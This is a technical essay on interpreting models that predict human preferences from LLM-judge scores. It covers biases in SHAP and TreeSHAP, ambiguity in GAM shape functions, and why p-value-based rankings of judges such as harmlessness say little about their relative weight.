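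The error can even reverse a sign. Liu and colleagues construct two trees that both predict 10 when two inputs are both low or both high, and −5 when they differ. Both inputs are low in 20% of the data and high in 60%, and each mixed combination makes up 10%. The average prediction is 7, so for a case with two low inputs, the Shapley values divide a difference of 3 between the inputs. The inputs play identical roles, so each should get 1.5 under either reading of "absent". The path-dependent version gives the first input 4.25 in the tree that splits on it first and −1.25 in the other tree. These values are also the limits as the sample grows, so more data wouldn't correct them.

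Amoukou and colleagues measured the error in Shapley values estimated for a random forest, taking the observational values as the truth. They fitted the forest to 10,000 observations with five inputs, every pair correlated at 0.7. The relative errors in the five values added up to 3.31 on average for TreeSHAP, or about 66% per input, and to 0.90 for their own estimator, which works from the leaves of the trees. TreeSHAP did well when the inputs were independent. On a dataset with 12 inputs, it took 3 seconds and their estimator took about a minute.

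The problem is also common in practice. Liu and colleagues fitted boosted trees to 96 real datasets and compared the importance of each effect under the path-dependent calculation and an exact interventional one. They found differences of more than 30% among the leading effects in 33 of the datasets. XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular packages for boosted trees, use the path-dependent version.

An interventional version of TreeSHAP avoids this bias by using a background sample of real responses. Its accuracy depends on the size of that sample. Differences of more than 30% remained in 18 datasets with 50 background responses and in 9 with 100. Liu and colleagues suggest doubling the sample and checking whether the results change. For ten judges and a few thousand responses, the extra computing time is small, so there is little reason to use the path-dependent version.

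### Uses on preference and scoring data

*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti et al., 2025) applied SHAP to a similar problem, working out which qualities make people prefer one step-by-step explanation to another. The data were 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots' answers, and 80 questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OLMo 32B each scored the explanations on 12 attributes, and three of the paper's authors scored a sample by hand. A LightGBM model then predicted the human preferences from each scorer's attribute scores separately.

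They concluded that correctness, plausibility and completeness are among the top predictors, "suggesting that human annotators place particular emphasis on" these qualities. Their results support only part of this. They list the five most influential attributes for each of the four scorers on each of the two datasets, which makes eight lists. Correctness is on all eight and completeness is on seven, but plausibility is on five, including only one of the four for MT-Bench. Informativeness, which their conclusion leaves out, is on seven.

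The directions of the effects are even less consistent. Conciseness raises the predicted preference on three lists and lowers it on two. With Gemini's scores, its effect is negative on Chatbot Arena and positive on MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, informativeness has a negative effect with the scores from GPT-4o and OLMo, and an explanation's consistency with the question has a negative effect with the scores from OLMo and the human scorers. People are unlikely to dislike consistency with the question, so that negative effect more likely comes from correlated scores or chance.

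There is reason to suspect that the attribute scores are strongly correlated, because each model scored all 12 attributes in a single call, which encourages a halo effect. In one example from the paper, GPT-4o gave an explanation with an algebraic error the maximum score on every attribute, including correctness. The correctness and plausibility scores may therefore be nearly the same, and how credit is divided between them depends on the version of SHAP, which the paper doesn't name. It also doesn't report how accurately the LightGBM models predicted preferences. The Shapley values do support the weaker claim that scores labelled "correctness" help the fitted models predict preferences, whichever scorer produces them.

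Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, were more careful about accuracy. They trained six DeBERTa neural networks to score school essays, then used random forests to explain the scores. They had about 12,700 essays for each of three writing prompts, and trained one network per prompt for each of two traits, expression and conventions. Each forest predicted one network's scores from 61 measurable features of the text, such as clause length and vocabulary.

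A forest used this way is a surrogate, and its fidelity is the R² of its predictions against the other model's output. Hemenway and Wolfe checked fidelity before computing any Shapley values. The forests reached 0.81 to 0.95 on held-out essays. Regressions on a few groups of features, chosen by theory, reached only 0.33 to 0.57, even on the essays used to fit them. Those groups were easy to name, but interpreting the regressions would have described a model that behaved quite differently from DeBERTa.

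They then computed interventional TreeSHAP values and ranked the features by mean absolute value. Cohesion strength ranked first for all six networks, and the two traits shared 75% to 90% of their top 20 features. For expression, features that matched the scoring rubric accounted for 90% to 95% of the importance among the top 15. For conventions, which covers grammar and mechanics, they accounted for only 12% to 18%.

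The values support the claim that the forests rely heavily on cohesion strength. The name is somewhat misleading, because the feature combines word overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences, so it partly measures length. Another leading feature, response completeness, counts sentences up to five. Hemenway and Wolfe don't conclude that the conventions networks are invalid, because their data can't separate three explanations: the networks may have relied on general quality, the grammar features may have been too crude, or the matching of features to the rubric may have been incomplete.

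A surrogate can also have high fidelity while using different inputs from the original. Suppose a scoring model depends only on truthfulness, and the surrogate has consistency scores but no truthfulness scores. If the two correlate at 0.9, as in the example, the surrogate would reach an R² of 0.81, the bottom of the range for these forests, and SHAP would attribute its predictions entirely to consistency. Anyone who explains a neural preference model with a forest trained on judge scores runs the same risk whenever the panel lacks a judge for something the network uses.

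### What the values can't tell about a changed score

A score's Shapley value does not show how the prediction would change if the score changed. People often read a positive value as a sign that raising the score would raise the prediction, and a value of zero as a sign that changing it would have no effect. But under the prediction T + 2H, a response with average truthfulness has a Shapley value of zero for T, and one more point of truthfulness would still raise its prediction by 1.

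When a feature's curve rises and then falls, its Shapley value can be positive where the curve is falling. Suppose the prediction rises by one point for each point of explanatory depth up to a score of 3, then falls by one point for each point after that, and that depth scores are spread evenly from 0 to 4. The average contribution is 1.75. A response with a score of 3.5 contributes 2.5, so its Shapley value is +0.75, even though adding more depth would lower the prediction.

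In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, each input's value depends only on its own curve. Interventional SHAP has both properties. The proof doesn't cover observational SHAP, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it.

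Suppose someone wants to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds to small changes in one score, such as "rising" and "falling", and sees only the attributions. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly recognising one behaviour and specificity the probability of correctly recognising the other, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

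which is no better than a coin flip.

The result depends on two conditions. The background data must include scores outside the neighbourhood of interest, which is nearly always true. The family of possible models must be rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the neighbourhood with freely chosen straight-line pieces outside it. The proof adjusts those outside pieces until the average, and with it the attribution, takes any desired value. A linear model fails the second condition, and its attributions do reveal the slope, except for a response that is exactly average. Bilodeau and colleagues had neural networks in mind. The theorem doesn't cover forests, because their predictions change in steps, but the same adjustment works with steps.

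A worst-case theorem does not establish how often the problem arises. In a simple family of curves with random coefficients, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope in at least a quarter of cases. They also trained neural networks, but no forests, on five tabular and three image datasets and tested whether one could infer the direction or size of the response to small changes from the attributions. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based on the local slope did much better on some of the tabular data.

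An alternative is to query the model directly, by changing a score and recomputing the prediction. This can take thousands of predictions for a network with many inputs, but it is easy for a panel of judges. A judge that scores from 0.0 to 4.0 to one decimal has only 41 possible scores, so with ten such judges, testing every change to a single score takes 410 predictions per response. The results are exact for the forest, but many will involve score combinations that were almost absent from its training data.

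## Reading a GAM: the curve for each judge

Because a GAM has no interactions, a rise from 2 to 3 on truthfulness adds the same amount to every prediction, so one curve per judge shows everything the model does with that judge's scores. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) states the usual view that the curves "precisely describe the contribution of each individual feature variable". This is true of the fitted function, but it is less certain that the curves also describe the raters, because quite different curves can give nearly the same predictions, and the fitting method helps determine which one is plotted.

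### How the software fits a curve

Each curve is usually a spline. As Simpson (2025) explains in *Method*, a guide to GAMs for animal scientists, a spline is a weighted sum of basis functions, which are fixed humps spread along the scale:

fₖ(s) = β₁b₁(s) + β₂b₂(s) + … + β_M b_M(s).

The humps, or basis functions, are fixed, and fitting chooses the weights β that make each one tall, short or negative. More humps allow finer detail. In the common cubic version, M basis functions divide the scale into M − 3 pieces. Sprejer and colleagues used 5 to 10 basis functions per judge, which would divide a scale from 0 to 4 into anything from two pieces of 2 points each to seven pieces of about 0.6 points each.

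With enough humps, a curve can follow the noise in the labels. The program therefore minimises the squared error plus a penalty on bending:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + Σₖ λₖ ∫ fₖ″(s)² ds.

The second derivative f″ is the rate at which the slope changes, so it is zero for a straight line. The smoothing parameter λ sets how heavily the model penalizes curvature. When λ is zero, the curve follows the data as closely as its basis functions allow. As λ grows, the curve approaches a straight line, which can still be steep because the penalty applies only to changes in slope.

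The modeller rarely picks λ by hand. Wood's *Generalized Additive Models* lists several automatic methods, including generalised cross-validation, which estimates the error on data left out of the fit. Sprejer and colleagues searched λ values from 0.1 to 100. pyGAM, a Python package for fitting GAMs, reports each curve's effective degrees of freedom, which measure how flexible the curve is after the penalty is applied. If a judge's curve has a value near 1, it is almost a straight line. In the package's example, which predicts wages from year, age and education, the curves together have 45 coefficients but only about 19 effective degrees of freedom.

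The predictions alone don't determine the height of each curve, because adding a constant Δ to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025, *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*). The software fixes the heights by making each curve average zero over the training responses. The constant β₀ then equals the mean label.

### From a curve to a prediction

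Many reports show partial dependence plots instead of shape functions. To draw one for judge k, the program sets that judge's score to x for every response, leaves the other scores alone and averages the predictions. In a GAM the average is

PDₖ(x) = β₀ + fₖ(x) + Σ_{j≠k} mean(fⱼ) = β₀ + fₖ(x),

because the other curves average zero. The plot is therefore the shape function, moved up by the constant. In a forest, the same plot can hide interactions. For the six-response tree, the plot for conciseness rises from 4.5 to 6, although conciseness adds nothing for untruthful answers and three points for truthful ones.

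Here is an invented truthfulness curve, fitted to 1,600 responses with scores rounded to whole numbers.

| Truthfulness score | Contribution | 95% band | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.2 | ±0.8 | 20 |
| 1 | −2.2 | ±0.4 | 80 |
| 2 | −1.4 | ±0.2 | 300 |
| 3 | +0.5 | ±0.1 | 800 |
| 4 | +0.6 | ±0.2 | 400 |

Suppose the constant is 5.5 and a response's other scores add 0.4. With a truthfulness score of 2, the model predicts 5.5 − 1.4 + 0.4 = 4.5. With a score of 3, it predicts 5.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 6.4, a gain of 1.9.

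The steep rise from 2 to 3 looks like a threshold that an answer has to pass before raters like it. Above 3 the curve reaches a plateau, where another point of truthfulness adds only 0.1. A bump, where the curve rises and then falls, would suggest that raters prefer a middling score, which is plausible for explanatory depth but suspicious for truthfulness.

The plateau at the bottom is much less certain than the one at the top, because only 20 responses scored 0. If the errors at 0 and 1 are independent, the difference between their contributions is 0 ± 0.9, so raters might well prefer a 1 to a 0 by most of a point. At the top, the difference between 3 and 4 is 0.1 ± 0.2. A histogram under the curve shows how many responses received each score, and I would distrust any published curve without one.

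The height of a curve is relative to the average over the training data. A contribution of −1.4 at a score of 2 means that such answers get 1.4 points less for truthfulness than answers get on average. It doesn't show that raters dislike them. If the training data had contained equally many answers at each score, this curve would have averaged −0.94, so the software would have moved it up by 0.94 and lowered the constant by the same amount. A score of 2 would then have appeared at −0.46, but the step from 2 to 3 would still have been worth 1.9.

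The horizontal scale is just as arbitrary. Suppose the judge reported s²/4 instead of s, so that the scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 became 0, 0.25, 1, 2.25 and 4. The order of the responses stays the same, and a redrawn curve can give each one the same contribution. But the step worth 1.9 now covers 1.25 points, so its slope falls to 1.52, and the top plateau grows from a quarter of the scale to nearly half. A refitted spline would differ slightly, because the penalty now measures bending on the new scale. The GAM of Sprejer and colleagues could stay accurate when they distorted their judges' scores because its curves could adjust to the new scales.

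A steep curve is therefore poor evidence that one judge matters more than another. It is safer to compare how much each curve changes between the same two percentiles of that judge's scores. In the example, going from the 10th percentile (a score of 2) to the 90th (a score of 4) adds 2.0 points.

### One number per judge

Three summaries of a curve are in common use. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2025) describes the mean absolute contribution over the training data as the typical choice. Zhang and colleagues also mention the variance of the contributions. The third summary is the range from the curve's lowest point to its highest. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* offers both this range and an average. It fits an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM whose curves are built from many small trees.

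We can compare the summaries by adding two judges to the example. Conciseness contributes −0.6 for half of the responses and +0.6 for the other half. Harmlessness contributes +0.1 for 98% of responses and −4.9 for the 2% that are harmful.

| Judge | Mean absolute contribution | Variance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.80 | 0.89 | 2.8 |
| Conciseness | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| Harmlessness | 0.20 | 0.49 | 5.0 |

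Harmlessness comes last, second or first, depending on the column. The mean absolute contribution hides rare but severe effects. The variance gives them more weight because it squares each contribution, but it still shrinks as harmful answers become rarer. The range does not depend on frequency, but it often depends on the ends of the scale, where the fewest responses support the curve. None of the three shows whether a curve rises, falls or does both.

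The variance is half the permutation importance. The mean absolute contribution equals the mean absolute interventional Shapley value, because in an additive model a score's Shapley value is the height of the centred curve at that score.

Large individual contributions can also cancel each other out. Bosschieter and colleagues simulated a million cases with two highly correlated inputs, where the label depended on which input was larger. The two curves ran in opposite directions, and the inputs' combined contribution was smaller on average than either input's contribution alone. Two judges with nearly the same scores could likewise both rank high in importance when only the small difference between their scores affects the prediction.

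### When judges overlap

Concurvity occurs when curves for the other judges could approximate one judge's curve. Zhang and colleagues show why this makes the curves ambiguous. If some function hₖ(sₖ) is nearly equal to a sum of functions of the other scores, Σ hⱼ(sⱼ), then for any number Δ the model

β₀ + [fₖ(sₖ) + Δhₖ(sₖ)] + Σ_{j≠k} [fⱼ(sⱼ) − Δhⱼ(sⱼ)]

predicts almost the same as the original. Centring doesn't help, because what moves between the curves is a shape and not a constant.

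In the earlier example with truthfulness (T) and logical consistency (L), the true slopes are 1 and 0 and the scores correlate at 0.9. A model with a slope of 0.5 for each has an extra squared error of 0.25 × Var(T − L) = 0.05, which lowers R² from 0.58 to 0.555. Both models fit reasonably well, but one gives logical consistency no weight and the other gives it as much weight as truthfulness. With 1,600 responses, a linear regression would usually estimate the slope of T to within 0.1, or to within about 0.3 if the correlation were 0.99. Flexible curves are harder to estimate accurately than straight lines.

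mgcv's *GAM concurvity measures*, part of Wood's R package for GAMs, describes a check. It splits a curve f into a part g that the other curves could reproduce and a remainder, then compares their sizes:

concurvity = ‖g‖² / ‖f‖².

The result runs from 0 (no problem) to 1 (no way to separate the curves). For T's straight line in the example, it is 0.9² = 0.81. The package reports three versions. The first uses the fitted curve and can be too optimistic. The second uses the worst curve the basis allows and is pessimistic. The third compares the basis functions themselves, which avoids both faults but is harder to interpret. It makes sense to compare each judge with all the others together, since several judges can jointly reproduce a curve that none could reproduce alone.

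Algorithms divide credit between overlapping inputs differently. When Bosschieter and colleagues gave an EBM two identical inputs, each curve got half of the effect. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* instead proposes a penalty on correlations between curves. Zhang and colleagues note that this penalty makes the model use only one of two identical inputs, chosen arbitrarily. They also tested the penalty on two inputs correlated at 0.9, with a label that depended mainly on the smaller of the two. A stronger penalty made the curves less correlated, but they remained nonlinearly related. A judge with a duplicate can therefore get all, half or none of the credit, depending on the software.

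### What smoothing removes

The penalty is hardest on narrow features. Suppose the true curve is a wave of height a and frequency ω, and the responses are spread evenly. The squared second derivative of a fitted wave of height b is proportional to ω⁴b², so the program minimises

(a − b)² + λω⁴b²,

with λ scaled to the average response. The solution is b = a / (1 + λω⁴). If λω⁴ is 0.1, the fitted wave keeps 91% of its height. A wave half as wide has twice the frequency, which raises λω⁴ to 1.6, and it keeps only 38%.

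Strong smoothing can even hide a real effect. If raters like medium explanatory depth and dislike both extremes equally, the best straight line through a symmetrical set of scores is flat, so the judge seems not to matter.

The splines also blur thresholds. In the rubric of Sprejer and colleagues, false core claims cap a truthfulness score at 0.9. If raters react strongly to such claims, their liking might jump between 0.9 and 1.0, but a spline with two to seven pieces would turn this jump into a gradual rise over a wider range of scores. The search over settings favoured simple curves because they predicted best on limited, noisy data, so the smoothness of the curves doesn't show that the raters' preferences are smooth.

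*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compares GAMs on records of 24,508 intensive-care patients. Doctors often skip one measure of lung function for healthier patients, and the gaps in the dataset were filled with the mean, 332, so predicted mortality should drop sharply at that value. An EBM showed the drop, but a spline with 50 basis functions missed it and was distorted from about 300 to 600. A scoring pipeline that fills in a default value whenever a judge's reply is unreadable could create the same problem.

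In *Checking & Selecting GAMs*, Wood recommends checking that the number of basis functions isn't too low, because the defaults are "essentially arbitrary". One simple test is to double the number, refit the model and compare the curves.

### Where responses are few

The penalty applies along the whole scale, but most responses usually fall in one part of it. Where responses are sparse, the penalty mostly determines the curve's shape, extending the nearby trend in a nearly straight line. Outside the range of the data, pyGAM continues the line.

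The band around the curve doesn't fully reflect this. In Wood's account, it comes from a distribution for the coefficients with covariance

(XᵀX + λS)⁻¹σ²,

where X holds the values of the basis functions for each response, S encodes the bending penalty and σ² is the noise variance. A larger λ makes the band narrower. The calculation assumes that the chosen λ is right and that a sum of smooth curves is the correct form, so a band can be narrow because of the smoothness assumption rather than the data. Chang and colleagues found that splines were overconfident in regions with few samples.

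This matters for the curves in Faustino's post, which rise steadily for relevance, reasoning, conciseness and style, but are flat or oscillate for harmlessness, privacy and bias. Fernando Avalos, who wrote that part of the post, concludes that the model either ignores the safety scores or treats them inconsistently. That is a fair description of the function, but a curve can also oscillate because it was fitted to few responses at some scores, as would happen if nearly all the answers were safe. The number of responses at each score would help to show whether the raters or sparse data caused the pattern.

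### Veto rules and interactions

Some preferences don't fit a sum of curves. Suppose raters score every unsafe answer 0, safe answers with low quality 4, and safe answers with high quality 8. Quality is independent of safety, and half of the answers have high quality. The table shows the best additive fit for two datasets.

| Answer | True label | Sum of curves, 50% unsafe | Sum of curves, 2% unsafe |
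|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, low quality | 0 | −1 | −1.96 |
| Unsafe, high quality | 0 | 1 | 1.96 |
| Safe, low quality | 4 | 5 | 4.04 |
| Safe, high quality | 8 | 7 | 7.96 |

In the first dataset, the quality curve rises by 2 points. This is the average of quality's true effects, 0 for unsafe answers and 4 for safe ones, and it is wrong for both. In the second, the curve rises by 3.92 points, which is nearly right for safe answers. But the model also gives unsafe answers almost 4 extra points for quality, although the raters give them none. With more judges, high scores from the other judges could outweigh the safety penalty.

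Failing to capture a veto barely lowers a GAM's accuracy. When 2% of answers are unsafe, the sum of curves still has an R² of 0.98. Sprejer and colleagues' neural network, which can represent a veto, beat their GAM by only 0.003 in R², but there could still be a veto that few answers triggered.

The usual remedy is to add pairwise terms, so that the model includes a surface fⱼₖ(sⱼ, sₖ) for some pairs of judges. Ten judges form 45 pairs. By default, InterpretML picks 0.9 times as many pairs as there are inputs, which would be nine here. A reader of a default EBM therefore needs the surfaces as well as the curves.

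Pairwise terms bring back a worse form of the ambiguity that centring removed. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) notes that a surface can absorb a single judge's curve without changing any prediction. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019), Lengerich, Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that gives credit only when two yes-or-no conditions both hold. They write the rule as four sets of curves and surfaces that seem to contradict one another but produce identical outputs.

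Their solution, purification, moves as much as possible out of the surface and into the curves. For the veto rule with half of the answers unsafe, start with everything in the surface:

1. The surface is 0 and 0 for unsafe answers, and 4 and 8 for safe ones.
2. Move the mean of each safety row, 0 and 6, into the safety curve. The surface becomes 0 and 0 for unsafe answers, and −2 and 2 for safe ones.
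3. Move the mean of each quality column, −1 and 1, into the quality curve. The surface becomes 1 and −1 for unsafe answers, and −1 and 1 for safe ones.
4. Move the mean of the safety curve, 3, into the constant, which leaves −3 for unsafe answers and +3 for safe ones.

The surface now contains only the part that a sum of curves cannot represent. When some combinations of scores are more common than others, the program must weight the means and may have to repeat the steps.

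Purification can completely change an interpretation. In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, Lengerich and colleagues found that the raw surface for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and that purification corrected this. In a model of criminal reoffending, many raw curves had the opposite sign to the purified ones.

The purified curves still depend on the data. In the veto example, the effect of quality is ±1 in one dataset and ±1.96 in the other, although the raters follow the same rule in both. Lengerich and colleagues therefore insist on specifying the distribution before interpreting any effect.

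Changing the label's scale can sometimes remove an interaction. If raters multiply two quality scores, s₁ and s₂, the logarithm of the label is a sum of two curves, since log(s₁s₂) = log s₁ + log s₂. This doesn't work for a strict veto, which makes the label zero, because zero has no logarithm. When the veto is known in advance, applying it as a separate rule and fitting the GAM only to safe answers is simpler.

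### Equally accurate GAMs with different curves

Chang and colleagues tested how much the curves depend on the algorithm. They fitted nine kinds of GAM to ten classification datasets from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice, with 457 to 284,807 cases and 6 to 57 inputs. They repeated each fit on five random splits of the data. Four kinds did about equally well, with average AUROCs between 0.864 and 0.866: EBMs, boosted trees with a single split each, splines, and FLAM, which builds curves from flat steps.

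Their curves could differ on whether an input had any effect. One example is a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Florida that records whether they reoffended. A version of the EBM that always picks the most useful input next showed no effect of race, while the spline model showed a strong one. FLAM showed no effect of the length of a defendant's stay in custody, while in the spline model the risk rose steeply with it. The three models' AUROCs were 0.745, 0.743 and 0.742, with standard deviations of about 0.015 across the splits.

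Overall accuracy can't settle such a disagreement, because removing a whole curve may barely change it. Removing race from the standard EBM raised the loss by only 0.1% overall, but by 6% for the 31 Asian defendants. Similarly, a preference model could lose a harmlessness judge that matters for a few answers with little change in its overall accuracy.

Chang and colleagues tested how well GAM algorithms recover known curves. They fitted five kinds of GAM to real data, used each one to generate new labels, and measured how closely every algorithm recovered the generating curves. Algorithms tended to do best on labels from their own kind of model. On a scale where 100 is the best algorithm and 0 the worst, the worst-case scores, averaged over six datasets, were 54 for FLAM, 52 for boosted trees, 38 for EBMs, 35 for splines and 20 for logistic regression. Splines also had the largest gap between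 their rank for accuracy and their rank for recovering the curves.

Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs, but this advice may not carry over to judge scores. They left out the small datasets on which smoothing can help most, and a few thousand noisy ratings may be closer to those. Tree-based GAMs are also biased toward abrupt jumps, which they produced in the curve for blood pressure even when the generating curve was smooth.

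Later work supports the main finding, with some qualification. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) sampled 100 sets of curves from one family of GAMs, all with a loss close to the best. On a diabetes dataset and the intensive-care data, many of the curves followed similar trends, but some varied. Zhang and colleagues simulated a label that depended directly on three inputs, then replaced one of them with an input that had no direct effect. The error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 between runs. InterpretML's developers also warn that curves may differ from those of earlier versions because the default fitting procedure changed in February 2024.

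None of these studies used judge scores, but scores from a panel of judges have the same strong correlations that make curves ambiguous. Fitting both a spline GAM and an EBM takes minutes. A threshold or plateau that appears in both is much less likely to be a product of the algorithm.

### Monotone constraints

A monotone constraint prevents a curve from ever falling, or from ever rising. A constraint against falling makes sense when there is good reason, independent of the data, to believe that more of a quality can't make an answer worse. Truthfulness is a reasonable candidate, but conciseness and explanatory depth are not, since an answer can be too short or too detailed. For these, pyGAM offers a concave constraint, which allows a single peak. Constraints are most useful where there are few responses, because they remove dips that only reflect noise.

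However, a constraint can hide a real negative effect by shifting it to another judge. Suppose the labels follow T − 0.3L, where T is the truthfulness score and L is the logical consistency score, and the two scores correlate at 0.9. If the modeller doesn't let L's curve fall, it becomes flat, and the slope of T drops from 1 to 1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73. The squared error rises by only 0.3² × 0.19 = 0.017. The plot then makes it look as if raters ignore logical consistency and care less about truthfulness than they do.

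A negative slope may also improve the predictions, for example by cancelling a length bias in another judge's scores. Forbidding negative slopes would then leave that bias in the predictions.

For this reason, InterpretML recommends fitting the model without constraints and adjusting the curve afterwards. The adjustment replaces the curve with a close monotone one and doesn't change the other judges' curves or the pairwise surfaces. If the prediction must never fall as the constrained judge's score rises, any surface that includes that judge therefore has to be removed. Plotting the curve before and after the adjustment shows where the constraint changed the fit, and the number of responses in that range helps to decide whether the original dip was noise.

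## Checking a published ranking of judges

Sprejer and colleagues ranked their ten judges by how much each contributes to the GAM's predictions, which they measured as 1 minus the p-value of the judge's curve. A judge with a p-value of 0.03 therefore gets an importance of 0.97. The ranking does not use the height, range or variance of the curves.

### The ranking and the safety reading

Sprejer and colleagues fitted the GAM 20 times, changing the smoothing strength by up to 20% and the number of spline components by up to two, and averaged each judge's importance over the runs. Truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency consistently ranked highest, followed closely by creativity and helpfulness. Honesty, harmlessness and explanatory depth ranked lowest. The importances varied little between runs, which they take as a sign that the ranking is reliable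 and that the model isn't fitting noise. They call the low rank of judges like harmlessness "a concerning finding for safety-critical applications".

The team's earlier post, which Faustino published in July 2025, reports a similar result. It used 10,000 responses, eight personas and a different panel that had separate judges for harmlessness, privacy and bias. The curves for those three judges were flat or oscillating. The post concludes that the model tends to put performance ahead of safety.

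The agreement between the two studies is weaker support than it looks because both took their responses from UltraFeedback and their labels from personas played by a language model. A shortage of harmful answers or a quirk of the personas would affect both. In the earlier post, three safety judges overlapped, so they could have ranked low because they split the weight among themselves. The later study eases this doubt because it used a single harmlessness judge, whose rubric also covers privacy and discriminatory language, and that judge still ranked near the bottom.

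### What a p-value measures

A judge's p-value is the probability that, if its true curve were flat, chance alone would produce a fitted curve at least as far from flat as the one observed. A flat curve means that the judge's scores add nothing once the model has the other nine. The documentation for the statistical language R describes the p-values for GAM curves as approximate and states the hypothesis being tested as "each smooth term is zero". A small p-value is evidence that the judge adds something, but the amount may be very small.

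For a straight line, the calculation divides the slope by its standard error to get a number t, then looks up how often chance would produce a t at least that far from zero. The standard error is

SE = √(σ² / (n·uₖ)),

where σ² is the noise variance, n is the number of responses and uₖ is the part of the variance in judge k's scores that the other judges can't predict. In the example with truthfulness (T), logical consistency (L) and harmlessness (H), the noise variance is 0.84 and u for T is 0.19. With 1,600 training responses, the standard error for T is √(0.84/304) = 0.053, and t is 1/0.053 = 19.

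We can add a fourth judge, for style, whose scores have a variance of 1 and are independent of the others. Raters care only slightly about style, so its slope is 0.1.

| Judge | Slope | Loss on removal, as a share of label variance | t | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 9.5% | 19.0 | 1.000 |
| H | 2 | 8% | 17.5 | 1.000 |
| Style | 0.1 | 0.5% | 4.4 | 1.000 |
| L | 0 | 0 | Near 0 | Anywhere from 0 to 1, 0.5 on average |

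T, H and style get the same 1 − p score to three decimals, although removing T would reduce accuracy 19 times as much as removing style. L has no effect, so its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Its score therefore averages 0.5 and has a one in ten chance of exceeding 0.9. On a bar chart of these scores, a useless judge can easily look half as important as the best one.

The sample output in the pyGAM guide shows the same crowding on real data. In its wage model, the p-values are 0.0055 for year and 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶ for both age and education, so the importances would be 0.994, 1.000 and 1.000. The smaller p-value is the gap between 1 and the next smaller number in ordinary computer arithmetic, so even the unrounded importances would not distinguish age from education.

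More data also raises 1 − p, even when nothing about the raters has changed. With the slope fixed at 0.1, the style judge's importance would typically be 0.72 with 100 responses (t = 1.1), 0.97 with 400, and 1.000 with 1,600.

There is a link between the p-value and removal importance. For a linear model,

t² = n × (removal importance) / σ².

A judge's 1 − p falls below 0.95 only if t is below 1.96. In the example, this requires a removal importance below 1.96² × 0.84 / 1,600 = 0.002, or 0.1% of the label variance. Every judge that adds more than this scores between 0.95 and 1, while judges that add almost nothing are spread over the rest of the scale. The GAM of Sprejer and colleagues had nearly the same R² and the same number of training responses, so the cutoff for a straight-line curve would be about the same. For a curve with four effective degrees of freedom, it would be about 0.25%.

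A low score on this measure is more informative than a high one. If harmlessness scored well below 0.95, it added hardly any accuracy beyond the other nine judges on these data. The order of the judges scoring near 1.000 is very weak evidence of their relative weight.

Two judges that improve the predictions equally can also get different importances if one has a more flexible curve. A curve with more effective degrees of freedom can fit more noise, so the test requires a larger improvement to give a small p-value. If a curve reduces the squared error by nine times the noise variance, its importance is 0.997 with one degree of freedom, 0.94 with four and 0.66 with eight.

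### Software warnings about p-values

pyGAM prints a warning with its summary table that the p-values are typically too low if the program estimates the smoothing parameters from the data, though they behave correctly if the modeller fixes those parameters in advance. They are too low because the test treats the estimated smoothness as if it were already known. The warning applies to the model from Sprejer and colleagues, who searched for their smoothing parameters.

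Their paper doesn't name the software behind the GAM. Its linear baselines use StandardScaler from scikit-learn, which suggests the team worked in Python, where pyGAM is a natural choice. The import lines in their public code would show which package they used. Switching to mgcv, the main R package for GAMs, wouldn't remove the problem, because its documentation for *summary.gam* also warns that p-values ignore uncertainty about smoothing and are probably somewhat too low when that uncertainty is large.

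If the team used pyGAM, the version also matters. According to the release notes, version 0.7.2 (2018) added a warning that there is "likely a bug in the p-values", which is more serious than a known approximation. Anyone who plans to publish these values should find out whether the bug affects the installed version.

P-values that are too low would mostly raise importances at the bottom of the ranking. If every p-value were half what it should be, a useless judge would average 0.75 instead of 0.5, while a judge at 1.000 would stay there. This kind of error is therefore unlikely to explain why harmlessness ranks near the bottom.

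### Why 20 similar fits say little about sampling error

The study describes its 20 fits as independent training runs, but they appear to share one training set. With squared error and a fixed penalty, a GAM has a single best solution, so a new random start doesn't change the fit. The runs can differ only because of the small changes in settings.

Those changes are small. The original search covered a thousandfold range of smoothing parameters, while changing the parameter by 20% either way covers only a factor of 1.5. In the earlier example of a wave that keeps 91% of its height after smoothing, the same change would make it keep between 89% and 93%. Adding or removing two spline components can matter more when the model starts with only five, but a strong penalty limits that effect.

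Suppose L happens to get a p-value of 0.08 on the one sample available. Its importance is then 0.92, and 20 fits to that sample with similar settings will all give something close to 0.92, so the error bar will be tiny. This shows only that the settings hardly matter. With 20 fresh samples of 1,600 responses, L's importance would scatter over the whole range from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29.

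Importances near the top of the scale would vary little even across fresh samples. The style judge's t would vary by about 1 from sample to sample, but a t of 3.4 still gives an importance of 0.999. A judge with a small effect can therefore have an extremely stable importance of 1.000.

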